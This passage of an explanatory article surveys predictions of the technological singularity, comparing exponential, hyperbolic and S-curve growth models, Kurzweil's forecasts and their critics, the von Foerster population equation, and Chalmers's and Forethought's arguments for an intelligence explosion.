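# Predictions of the technological singularity and whether human concepts can keep up with them

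## What the singularity is and what it would mean to keep up with it

The technological singularity is a predicted period when technological change becomes so fast or so alien that human affairs as people now know them cannot continue. In most versions, the cause is machine intelligence. Once computers are better than people at inventing things, including better computers, the pace of events no longer depends on how quickly people can think. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several technology leaders, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, declared in 2026 that the singularity had already begun. Whether they were right depends largely on what "singularity" means, and writers have used the word in very different ways.

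### Where the word comes from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the idea into print in 1958 in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark did not mention thinking machines. The statistician I. J. Good added them to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion".

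Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the idea of a singularity with the creation of superhuman intelligence. By his own account, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The first printed use followed in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In that passage, reproduced in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, described a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected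 only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The Long Now Foundation explains Vinge's black hole metaphor by quoting Stephen Hawking's line that the laws of science and the ability to predict break down at a black hole's centre. Mathematicians use "singularity" in a related way, for a point where a formula stops giving a usable value. Some growth formulas have such a point and others do not, and a lot of confusion about the technological singularity comes from mixing up the two kinds.

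### Three kinds of growth

A quantity such as the output of an economy or the speed of a computer might stand at 1 today and be growing at 2% a year. How it grows from there depends on whether that rate stays the same or changes.

If the rate stays at 2% a year forever, growth is exponential. The quantity doubles about every 35 years, and after 50 years it is about 2.7 times its starting size. It grows without limit, but it is finite at any given date. An exponential curve also looks the same from every point along it, with the past seeming flat and the future steep, so no year stands out from the shape of the curve alone.

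Suppose instead that the percentage rate rises in proportion to the size, so the quantity grows at 2% when it stands at 1, at 4% when it stands at 2 and at 20% when it stands at 10. This is hyperbolic growth, written dA/dt = 0.02A². The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of them fits inside 50 years. The solution is A = 50/(50 − t), whose denominator is zero at t = 50.

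An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes growth that slows as a quantity nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, growth under the equation dA/dt = 0.005(5 − A)A also begins at 2% a year. The quantity grows by the largest amount per year at half the ceiling, around year 55, and then levels off.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with a ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
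| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.59 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 2.02 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.33 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no meaningful value | 3.76 |

The three columns are nearly identical for the first ten years. With only a decade of slightly noisy measurements, all three curves would fit and there would be no good way to choose among them, even though one levels off at a ceiling and another reaches infinity.

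Any power of A above 1 produces hyperbolic growth, not just the square used in the example. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the proposed mathematical models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He found that infinities at a finite date are typical of models with increasing returns, in which doubling the quantity more than doubles the speed at which it grows. There are exceptions. If the speed outruns simple proportion by only a logarithmic factor, growth is faster than exponential but still finite at every date. When growth does follow a power above 1, the size of the power affects only when the quantity becomes infinite. With A², the example reaches infinity in year 50; with A to the power 1.1 and the same starting rate, it does so in year 500.

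### What an infinite value means

World population provides a recorded example of how a real quantity behaves as its formula approaches infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958. In *Doomsday*, they reasoned that human beings, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive. The growth rate would then rise with the population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes this in the same form as the example above, with growth roughly proportional to the square of the population. The fitted curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years.

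When the day came, there were a little over 8 billion people. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the doubling times, which show when population stopped following the hyperbola. Going from half a billion to one billion took more than 300 years, the next doubling took 121, and the one after that, to 4 billion in 1974, took 48. On a hyperbola, the following doubling should have taken about half as long, some 24 years, but it took another 48. Two equal doubling times in a row indicate exponential growth, and demographers now expect a peak of about 10.3 billion late in this century, which is closer to an S-curve. Population has therefore moved from the second column of the table to the first and seems to be moving towards the third.

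The formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026—they got it all wrong*. But the formula had no term for people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect an infinite population, and reads the date as a tongue-in-cheek way of saying that some limit on growth would have to take effect. The 1960 paper partly supports this reading, since it ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate control on births that would hold families to slightly more than two children.

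An infinite value, then, marks the point where a model stops describing its subject. In the worked example, the solution gives a quantity of minus 50 in year 51, which is not a meaningful forecast. Similarly, Newton's formula for gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but physicists don't expect to find one. Sandberg uses gravity to make the same argument about growth models and draws two conclusions. First, a blow-up date still deserves some attention because it suggests that something outside the equation will take over before then, perhaps a ceiling or a different kind of growth. Second, critics who dismiss the technological singularity because nothing real becomes infinite are rejecting a claim that hardly anyone who predicts a singularity makes.

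### Three schools and a longer list

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted predictions of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that technology helps people make more technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that people can therefore predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

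The intelligence-explosion school builds on the work of I. J. Good. It argues that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can lead to further technology that raises it again. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This process runs at the speed of electronics until it produces a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

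Vinge's school holds that minds more intelligent than humans will make the future different in kind from the present. Yudkowsky called this view the "Event Horizon", and Sandberg's term is "prediction horizon". Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a more intelligent mind will do without being at least as intelligent, so the future is completely unpredictable once such minds exist.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong form of the prediction horizon, which rules out any such description. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, because machines that improve themselves would outpace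 the old trend.

The conflict arises only when two strong claims cover the same years. A smooth curve could hold until machines overtake people, an explosion could follow, and the horizon could lie beyond it. Vinge told roughly this story in 1993. He used the steady progress of computer hardware to date the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to between 2005 and 2030, then described a runaway, and declined to say much about the world after it. Yudkowsky's objection still rules out counting evidence for one school as evidence for the others. Forty years of steady doubling in computing power support the smooth-curve view but give little evidence about whether an explosion will happen. If the doubling carried on undisturbed long after machines had passed human ability, that would count against an explosion.

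Sandberg's survey lists nine definitions of the singularity, compared with Yudkowsky's three schools. Besides the three already described, it includes technology that improves itself, the appearance of a superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation (as when single cells gave rise to bodies), a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflexion point of an S-curve, and progress that becomes literally infinite. On the inflexion-point definition, the singularity is the moment when progress is at its fastest and begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Yudkowsky rejected this definition because it names a point on a graph without any argument for why that point would matter. Sandberg adds that a singularity under most of these definitions might be local or global, and might take hours or centuries. People who agree that a singularity is coming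 can therefore have almost entirely different expectations of it.

### What "keeping up" can mean

The phrase "keep up" recurs in these descriptions. Kahn explains the singularity as the point where AI drives change "faster than humans can keep up". In the dictionary's second-oldest quotation, from a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". Neither quotation defines keeping up, which could mean at least three things: predicting what will happen, understanding it once it has happened, or judging whether it is good.

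People can predict a change without understanding it, or understand it without having predicted it, and the population formula illustrates both. Von Foerster and colleagues remarked that their equation fitted the record well enough even for a reader who did not accept the theory behind it. For about thirty years, someone could have used it to predict the world's population without understanding why it was growing as it did. The prediction then failed, for reasons that are well understood. Women now have 2.2 children on average, where they once had five. Even if events regularly surprise forecasters, people may still understand them perfectly well a few years later.

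Understanding can also lag behind events that no one disputes. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers that an AI model had written, on more than 370 open problems. According to Kahn, mathematicians expected to spend months or perhaps years working out what the proofs say. Evidence of such a delay is not evidence that humans are permanently unable to understand.

Judgement is harder to pin down because it depends on concepts that may themselves be changing. In his 2005 definition of the singularity, reprinted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Kurzweil claims that it will change the ideas people use to make sense of their lives, including their ideas about business and death. Vinge considered one such case, a mind that technology allows to live for ever. If it never grew, then after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person.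 It would therefore have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it had started as. Someone could forecast such a life correctly and follow every stage of it, and still not know whether to call it survival or whether to want it.

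## Kurzweil's case that technological change accelerates

The accelerating-change school makes the most exact predictions of the three, and Ray Kurzweil has developed them more than anyone else. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view, expecting roughly as much change in the next ten years as in the past ten. The mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

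In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. At a constant pace, the job would have taken ten thousand years. But if output doubles every year, fourteen years are enough, because the total by then is 16,383 times the first year's output and the whole genome requires only 10,000 times. The Human Genome Project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

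### The law of accelerating returns

The law begins with a feedback loop in which engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next. For example, they design new chips on computers that run on older ones. Technology therefore improves faster as it becomes more capable. As computers became more useful, people also spent more on developing them, which strengthened the effect. The industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

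Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. In his view, overall capability keeps rising because inventors replace the old technology with a new one, which begins its own S-curve.

Computing has moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and then integrated circuits. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, and found that each new technology took over as the last one reached its limits. The time this speed took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply on Edge to a critic of the chart, he added that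 plotting more machines reveals a "cascade" of individual S-curves within the larger trend.

This is the strongest part of his case, because it answers the usual objection to exponential forecasts. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply exponentially until they run out of food, and critics expect technology to level off in the same way. Someone who applied that argument to vacuum tubes in 1950 would have been right that tubes would stop improving, but computers kept improving because newer technologies replaced tubes. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he doesn't expect civilisation to approach that limit for a couple of centuries.

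Still, a series of S-curves does not have to add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology lasts 15 years and ends up a thousand times better than the one before. The envelope, the curve that runs along the tops of the S-curves, then doubles every 18 months. If the next technology arrives ten years late, or improves on its predecessor only tenfold, the envelope falls below that exponential, and nothing in the shape of an S-curve prevents this. Kurzweil's evidence that it won't happen is that it has not happened in four changes of technology, which is a respectable record. But according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and four cases are too few to support so strong a conclusion.

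Kurzweil also offers a mathematical model in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The computing power that a fixed sum buys is proportional to W, and people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. If spending on computers is constant, then dW/dt = cW, and W grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, at a rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W. With a suitable starting value, its solution is W = exp((c/g)·e^(gt)), which has one exponential inside another. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth, and its doubling time keeps shrinking.

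Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the exception that Sandberg found among the growth models. It describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so it contains no mathematical singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence.

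### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 starts from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his fitted curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He noted that even a large error in the estimate would move the date by only a few years, which is a real strength of the method. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate ten times too low makes the predicted date a little over three years too early.

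Hardware alone would not make a machine think, so Kurzweil also had to forecast software, which he expected to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so he predicted working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years and concluded that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that human judges exchanging text messages with a machine and with people could not tell them apart.

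AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the clearest reconstruction of Kurzweil's reasoning for dating the singularity to 2045 in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The reconstruction compares the computing power that industry builds each year with the power of all human brains, which Kurzweil put at 10²⁶ calculations per second.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
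| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computers | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computing power built each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times greater |

On the website for his book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the date of the singularity as 2045. He judged that the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to count.

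AI Impacts found several gaps in this argument. Most seriously, Kurzweil doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billionfold advantage. If the machines built each year in the early 2030s equal all the human brains on Earth, that already seems disruptive. His calculation also counts the computers built in a year instead of all those in use, though the two numbers are probably close. Finally, he argues that understanding of the brain is growing quickly but doesn't measure its progress in years, so nobody can check whether the software will be ready when the hardware is.

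The pace is a further difficulty. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and for the argument to hold, they must happen in roughly thirteen years, or one every five months. Kurzweil reports in the 2024 book that the computing power a dollar buys is doubling about every sixteen months. At that pace, thirty doublings would take forty years and end in the 2070s.

The same figure bears on whether growth has been double exponential, with the doubling time itself shrinking. The formula that Kurzweil fitted in 2001 implies a doubling time of a little over 14 months in 2000 and about 11 months in 2023, and his 2005 book gave it as about a year. If it had been shrinking, it should now be well below sixteen months, unless the two books measure different things. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2005, while eighteen yearly doublings would have given around 260,000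 times as much. That growth is extraordinary, and it came after many people expected Moore's law to fade, but it supports steady exponential growth rather than double exponential growth. Kurzweil told Science Friday that his chart is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is what a plain exponential looks like.

Kurzweil keeps both dates in the 2024 book, but he has somewhat changed his prediction for 2045 and lowered his estimate of the hardware needed for human-level AI. He now describes people in 2045 connecting their brains to computers and expanding their minds "many millions-fold", whereas in 2005 he predicted that the machines of 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. On Science Friday he put the hardware requirement at about a trillion calculations per second. Even if he meant a trillion for each dollar of a $1,000 computer, that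 is a twentieth of his 2001 estimate.

### Adams and Hanson

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces Kurzweil's practice of extending a doubling curve into the twenty-first century back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed that the world's coal output was doubling regularly and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. By 1909 he had extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

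Adams got his dates by taking square roots. In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he supposed that a mechanical phase of thought had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electrical phase would then last the square root of 300, about 17 years, and the next phase the square root of 17, about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a hundred years longer, the limit would fall in about 2025. The coal figures were real enough, but they can't justify this rule, because its predictions depend on the unit of time. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the electrical phase shrinks from 17 years to five.

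The economist Robin Hanson used better data and found a different pattern. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he examined estimates of world economic output over two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit them well. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry the doubling time is 6.3 years, although the world economy as a whole has not yet reached that speed because it still includes older ways of producing things.

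Growth became about 250 times faster with the first change and about 145 times faster with the second. After a third change of similar size, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the record "weakly suggests" that this could happen within a century. His caution is sensible, since he had only two changes to generalise from and his estimates for the distant past are rough.

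Hanson's account gives Kurzweil some support, because it also makes a very fast future look less strange when compared with the whole of history. But the two differ about what to expect before then. In Hanson's account, growth is steady within each period, so a farmer in 1500 could have studied a thousand years of records without finding a sign that factories were coming. If Hanson is right, a smooth trend today is weak evidence about when, or whether, the next jump will come.

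### The dispute over the milestone chart

Kurzweil's larger claims concern technological progress as a whole, which, unlike computing power, has no unit. He holds that the rate of major technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the original rate add up to about that total. To measure progress, he turned to a list of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web.

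Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each milestone happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, and the Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, meaning each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line.

The biologist PZ Myers argued in *Singularly Silly Singularity* (2009) that Kurzweil had hand-picked the events on the chart to make the line come out straight. The suspicion is fair, because anyone can change the spacing by grouping a thousand years of inventions into one milestone or splitting a decade into several.

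Kurzweil had already offered an answer in the 2005 book, which plotted fifteen lists of key events from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points scatter more widely, but they follow the same line. This deals with the charge that Kurzweil chose the events to suit himself. It is weaker evidence that the acceleration is real, because the lists are not fully independent. Two come from the physicist Theodore Modis, and all the compilers were modern people who know far more about the last two centuries than about the ninth century. If they all remember recent events in more detail, all fifteen lists will have the same bias.

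Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made a different objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). The chart's horizontal axis counts years before the present, so the line heads towards the present whenever somebody draws it. A Victorian would have filled the last stretch with the railway, the telegraph and the telephone, and seen events crowding together towards 1900. The "knee of the curve", where exponential growth seems to turn sharply upwards, also depends on how the graph is drawn, because its position changes with the scale. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that technology was just reaching the knee, and wrote in 2024 that the world had entered the steep part in the early 2020s.

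One way to meet Kelly's objection is to estimate the end date from the data. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who studies mathematical patterns in history, did this in *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018). He found that a hyperbola fits the milestones in Kurzweil's book extremely well, with the number of milestones per year inversely proportional to the time left before 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Both dates are close to the one in von Foerster's population equation, which Korotayev took as a sign that a real regularity lies behind all three.

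The fit shows that Kurzweil's milestones follow hyperbolic growth more closely than the exponential growth he describes. Korotayev argued that the end date is more likely to mark an inflexion point, after which the pace of change will begin to slow, than an explosion. The last few milestones almost entirely determine that date, because an event a million years ago fits a hyperbola ending in 2029 just as well as one ending in 2129. Lists that end around the year 2000, with short gaps between the last milestones, will therefore always give a date soon afterwards.

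### Modis and the missing milestones

In 2002 Modis grouped the events on thirteen lists into 28 major milestones, producing the most orderly version of the data. Kurzweil reproduced these milestones, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from them. He read them as the first half of an S-curve, in which growth eventually slows.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) measures how much complexity each milestone added to the world. He assumes that all 28 milestones were equally important, and that importance equals the added complexity multiplied by the length of the quiet period that followed. A milestone followed by 50 quiet years therefore added twice as much complexity as one followed by 100. He then fits two curves to the results. On one, the added complexity keeps growing exponentially from each milestone to the next. On the other, it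 peaks around 1990 and then shrinks, as the yearly growth of anything on an S-curve does.

| Milestone | If growth continues | If growth is an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

When Modis revisited the question for a conference in 2021, he counted no new milestones, although the exponential fit had predicted five. He wrote that there had been "many small ones", but none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

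The test is a little unfair to Kurzweil. Modis's exponential curve is based on the number of milestones rather than on years, so each gap between milestones is half the one before, and infinitely many would have occurred by about 2022. Kurzweil never predicted that. But his own rule also fails the test. If milestones were arriving at a rate of one every fourteen years in 2000, and that rate doubled each decade, there should have been at least three more by 2021.

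Kurzweil and Modis count recent milestones differently. Kurzweil points to social media and smartphones, which went from almost no use to constant use by most of the world's people. Modis has since revised his count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That milestone came ten years earlier than his S-curve had forecast, but still much later than the exponential trend predicted. He now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052.

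For the new study, Modis collected 128 events, 25 of them from the chatbot ChatGPT, and grouped them into time bins that grow geometrically wider towards the past. Such bins tend to produce milestones with geometrically shrinking gaps, whatever happened in history. Modis has also misjudged a limit to growth before. In *The End of the Internet Rush* (2005), he concluded from an S-curve that the number of internet users was nearing its ceiling, but it rose from about 1 billion that year to about 5.5 billion by 2024.

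### Why early data cannot settle it

Kurzweil and Modis can interpret the same data points so differently because an S-curve looks almost like an exponential for a long time. On an S-curve, the growth rate is r(1 − A/L), where A is the present size, L is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. When A is 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1%, and few historical records are accurate enough to reveal that. A ceiling a hundred times today's level also implies practically the same past as one ten thousand times today's level.

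The warning also comes late. By the time A reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by a tenth, which careful measurement might detect. A then reaches half its ceiling, where it stops accelerating, in only about three of its original doubling times. For a technology that doubles every sixteen months, that is about four years.

Modis's results fit this pattern. He reports that his two curves describe the milestones about equally well, except for the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates. In the later study, he adds that every milestone before the Renaissance follows a purely exponential trend and has hardly any influence on where the peak falls. So although the record goes back 700,000 years, to the taming of fire, the choice between the curves depends on roughly the last five hundred years. Adding older milestones would not help. Knowing what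 sets the ceiling would, but neither Kurzweil nor Modis knows this for technology as a whole.

### A curve that ended

World population is one case where the argument is over. Von Foerster and colleagues had a longer record than any computing trend, a good fit and a plausible reason for the acceleration, and their equation allows an exact comparison with later events. With the constants from their 1960 paper, it reads

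N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. For 1960, the bracket is 66.87, which becomes 64.1 when raised to the power 0.99, and the formula gives 2.8 billion people. For 2020 the bracket is only 6.87. Raised to the same power it becomes 6.74, and the answer is nearly 27 billion.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
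| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years, the data seemed to strongly support the formula. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the equation for decades, published an update in 1987 titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms found population still ahead in 1994, halfway between the original paper and the predicted date, but within a few years it had fallen behind for good.

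The formula's failure appeared in the growth rate before it appeared in the total population. The formula requires population to grow by 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which was about 1.9% in 1975 and rising. Actual growth was also about 1.9% in 1975, but it was falling from a peak of over 2% in the 1960s. The gap then widened, and by 2020 the formula required 14% a year while actual growth was about 1%. The total stayed above the curve for another twenty years after 1975 only because population had built up a lead. Someone who tracked only the total in 1990 would have thought the forecast was succeeding, even though the growth rate had stopped rising. A trend in computing or AI is therefore worth checking for changes in its doubling time, as well as for whether the latest point lies on the line.

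Population left the curve because families became smaller. Death rates had fallen first, which pushed growth above the curve in the middle of the century. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog's account of the equation, attributes the failure to the lack of any term for finite resources, but population left the curve well before it met such a limit. The account also notes that a curve with a slightly different exponent, which reaches infinity around 2100, fits the historical data reasonably well, so the date of 13 November 2026 was never as certain as its precision suggested.

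The blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay available in audio from SSC Podcast (2019), draws a lesson from this for economic growth. For most of history, he suggests, more people meant more inventors, whose inventions allowed the world to feed more people. That loop made growth hyperbolic. It broke around 1960, because richer families stopped having more children, so extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Alexander calls the argument very speculative, but it explains why the acceleration ended when it did, which curve-fitting alone can't. It also implies that the acceleration could resume if machines could do the work of inventors, because people could then turn wealth into research directly and growth would no longer depend on a growing population.

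## The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that would be better than people at designing machines. Since people had designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, so Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's premises show that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much or how quickly, so they don't guarantee an explosion. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep getting better forever but never get very far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) makes a similar criticism: an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something it needs. Later versions of the argument are mostly attempts to show that the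 improvements would be large and fast enough.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), a philosopher of mind, restated the argument in *The Singularity* so that anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

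1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the subject. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research.

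Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument is conclusive. Evolution, for example, may have needed enormous luck. But the main dispute is about what would happen after machines approached human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that they may get that far, and criticises the predictions about what comes next.

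Premise 2 requires that people build AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving does not give parents more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning seems to qualify, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers built today's AI this way and have extended the method many times, so premise 2 is fairly secure. However, it only requires machines slightly more intelligent than humans, whereas premise 3 requires machines that are far more intelligent.

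Chalmers bases premise 3 on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail if returns diminish, for example if a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series of such generations would end up only about 21% more intelligent than the system that started it.

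Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is plausible because small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer when an average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both replies seem right. The Turing example shows that design ability can matter a great deal, but the proportionality thesis claims much more than that.

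Chalmers himself lists three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles would prevent the sequence from running. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. A correlation obstacle would arise if, for example, machines became vastly better at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, and he considers these the most serious, especially a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. When he discussed prevention at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not stop such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

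Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computer designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that machines then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, even if the machines never become more intelligent. But faster computers require factories as well as designs, and faster thinking by the designers doesn't speed up construction. The most developed recent version of the argument avoids this problem by assuming that nobody builds new chips.

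### Counting the doublings

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a version of this argument for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In their "software intelligence explosion", the number of chips is fixed and only the software improves. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again.

Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so each doubling of it takes more work than the last. Suppose that AI has taken over all the research and that the first doubling of software capability takes 12 months. The same chips can then do research twice as fast.

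If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the software twice, so research has to grow by a factor of only 1.41 for one software doubling. Each software doubling therefore requires 1.41 times as much new work as the last. But research also runs twice as fast after each one, so the next takes about 0.71 times as long. The next doubling takes eight and a half months, and the one after that takes six. The total time approaches about 41 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite value.

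If r is 0.7, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2.69 for each doubling of the software. Research speed only doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and growth slows even though AI is doing all the research. In the growth formulas for the singularity, software of size A grows at a speed proportional to A raised to the power 2 − 1/r. Growth is hyperbolic when that power is above 1, which happens exactly when r is above 1.

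| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 | about 3,600 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
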